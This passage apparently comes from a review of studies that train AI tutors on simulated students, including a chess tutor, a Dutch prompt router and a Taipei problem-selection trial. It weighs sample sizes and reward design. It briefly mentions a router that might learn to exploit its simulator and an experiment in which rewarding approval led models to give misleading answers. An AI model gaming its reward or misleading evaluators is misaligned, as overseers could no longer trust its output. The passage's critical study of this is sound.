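The two extra scores make this result hard to interpret because the GPT-5.4 condition had neither. One penalised the tutor for misdescribing the board, such as by mentioning a piece that wasn't there, and the other rewarded the intended teaching style. Both multiplied the reward for the improved move, so a factual mistake could cancel most of that reward.

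These scores directly target accuracy and personalisation, the two ratings that improved most. Quality of guidance is a fairer test of the simulator, and its advantage over GPT-5.4 on that rating was only 0.23 points on a five-point scale. *StudentSim* defends the combination on the grounds that both extra scores are computed from the trained simulator's internal representations, which GPT-5.4 doesn't expose. But the researchers could have trained a tutor with their simulator alone, or given the GPT-5.4 condition a separate fact-checker.

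The sample was also small, with 74 annotations from eight players. The accuracy figures correspond to 56, 53 and 67 acceptable ratings, so the apparent harm from training with GPT-5.4 is a difference of three ratings, which could easily be chance. The trained simulator's lead is less likely to be chance, although some annotations covered the same material and so were not independent.

The chess players judged written advice, and no learner received tutoring. The experiment shows that experts can prefer a tutor trained on simulated results, but it did not test whether the tutor's advice would improve anyone's chess.

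### Dutch students and a choice of prompts

*Learning to Prompt* (Chang, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) tested a policy with real students in ordinary use. The policy, called a router, selects one of 20 tutoring prompts based on a lesson's subject and topic. For example, one prompt has the tutor ask guiding questions, while another has the student teach the tutor. The language model that talks to the student does not change.

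GPT-5-mini judges each conversation on 14 yes-or-no features of the tutor's teaching and the student's behaviour. The reward is a weighted sum of the answers, with larger weights for features that correlated more strongly with human-labelled learning outcomes. Chang and colleagues also rescaled the scores to reduce the mismatch between simulated and real conversations.

In simulation, the router scored 0.694 and the tutoring company's own expert-refined prompt scored 0.647. The live test covered 656 conversations with 359 Dutch high-school students in March and April 2026. The researchers randomly assigned each student to the router or the company's prompt. In this test, the router scored 0.565 and the company's prompt scored 0.569, a difference that chance could easily produce.

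The two results come from different versions of the router. The simulated score came after 16,000 training steps, but Chang and colleagues started the live router with 2,000 to avoid fitting it too closely to simulated students. The live router then continued to learn from real conversations, and 20% of the time it sampled a prompt instead of using the one it ranked highest. A fully trained router might have done better with real students, or worse if it had learned to exploit the simulator during the extra training.

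The router's behaviour does suggest that the simulator was misleading. It initially favoured having students teach the tutor, which had worked well in simulation, but switched to a prompt for warm, step-by-step coaching after training on real conversations. In the last week its score was slightly above the company's, 0.612 to 0.596, but with only 86 conversations that difference could also be chance.

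The score depends heavily on the student. In simulation, motivated students averaged 0.733 and unmotivated ones 0.544. That difference is four times the router's simulated advantage, so ordinary variation among real students could easily hide a gain the size of the router's.

Chang and colleagues also measured how often students went on to formal practice exercises, which can be counted without a judge model. Students did so after 19.6% of conversations with the company's prompt, 19.1% of those in which the router used the prompt it ranked highest, and 28.1% of those in which it sampled a prompt. The increase from 19.6% to 28.1% was not statistically significant.

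Conversations that led to practice had slightly higher judge scores (0.599 compared with 0.560), which is some evidence that the score reflects something useful. However, the company prompts the tutor to offer a practice button once the student shows enough understanding, so a capable student could raise both the score and the chance of practice, whatever the quality of the tutoring.

Among conversations of at least five turns, the router's were about three turns shorter. This comparison is less reliable than it looks because the choice of prompt can affect which conversations reach five turns. Across all conversations, length did not differ significantly.

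### Choosing the problem instead of the reply

The five-month trial in Taipei by Chung and colleagues is the strongest evidence that a policy planned in simulation can help people learn. The gain on the unassisted exam was 0.15 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of about 0.02 to 0.28, so the benefit is probably real but its size is uncertain.

The simulated student in this system is a small statistical model, partly calibrated on a pilot with real students. After each problem, the algorithm updates its estimates from what the student did and plans again.

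This arrangement limits the damage from a bad simulation, because a wrong prediction affects only one problem before new evidence arrives from the student. A tutor trained to write its own replies gets no such correction after training ends, so it keeps whatever it learned from errors in the simulation.

The benefit went mainly to beginners, who gained 0.215 standard deviations. Students with some Python experience gained almost nothing. Both groups in the trial completed about the same number of problems, so extra practice doesn't explain the result. Chung and colleagues found that longer study time and more attempts could account for it statistically, but they did not randomly assign how hard students worked, so they don't treat this as proof of the cause.

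All the students used the same chatbot, so the exam result provides no evidence that reinforcement learning can improve a tutor's replies, or that a simulated student is suitable for training a tutor to write them.

A judge model rated conversations in the adaptive group as more productive, meaning students more often asked for explanations and worked through errors instead of requesting the answer. The chatbot had not changed, so the choice of problems must have changed how students used it. A tutor's conversation score can therefore rise because students have more suitable problems, even when the tutor is no better.

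### The missing comparison

None of these studies trained one policy on outcome tests and another on expert preferences, then tested both with real users. Suh and colleagues held the reward constant, and Wu and colleagues combined a task score with a judge's rating. *StudentSim* describes three chess tutors, but none learned from experts' choices. The Dutch router learned from a judge model's scores. Chung and colleagues compared an adaptive sequence of problems with a fixed one.

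Adak and colleagues' audit of 88 tutoring studies doesn't contain such a comparison of learning either, because only the Taipei trial both optimised a policy and measured what real people learned.

The experiment by Wen and colleagues on misleading answers comes close, since it compared rewards for approval with rewards for correctness. But the approval came from ordinary evaluators and website users instead of experts, and people judged finished answers and programs instead of using a dialogue system to complete a task. The LearnLM trial in British schools involved real students and a tutor trained partly on educators' judgements, but it didn't compare that tutor with one trained on outcomes.

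Comparing results from separate studies can't show whether gains made in simulation carry over to people. LearnLM's students had a qualified teacher checking every message, while the Taipei students used a chatbot on their own for five months. Any difference between their results could come from the teachers, the subject, the length of the course or the underlying model.

Comparing how much people liked the two tutors would not be enough either. Adak and colleagues describe a trial of Ruffle&Riley, a system in which two AI agents guide a learner through a lesson. Learners found it more engaging than reading but did not learn significantly more from it in the short term.
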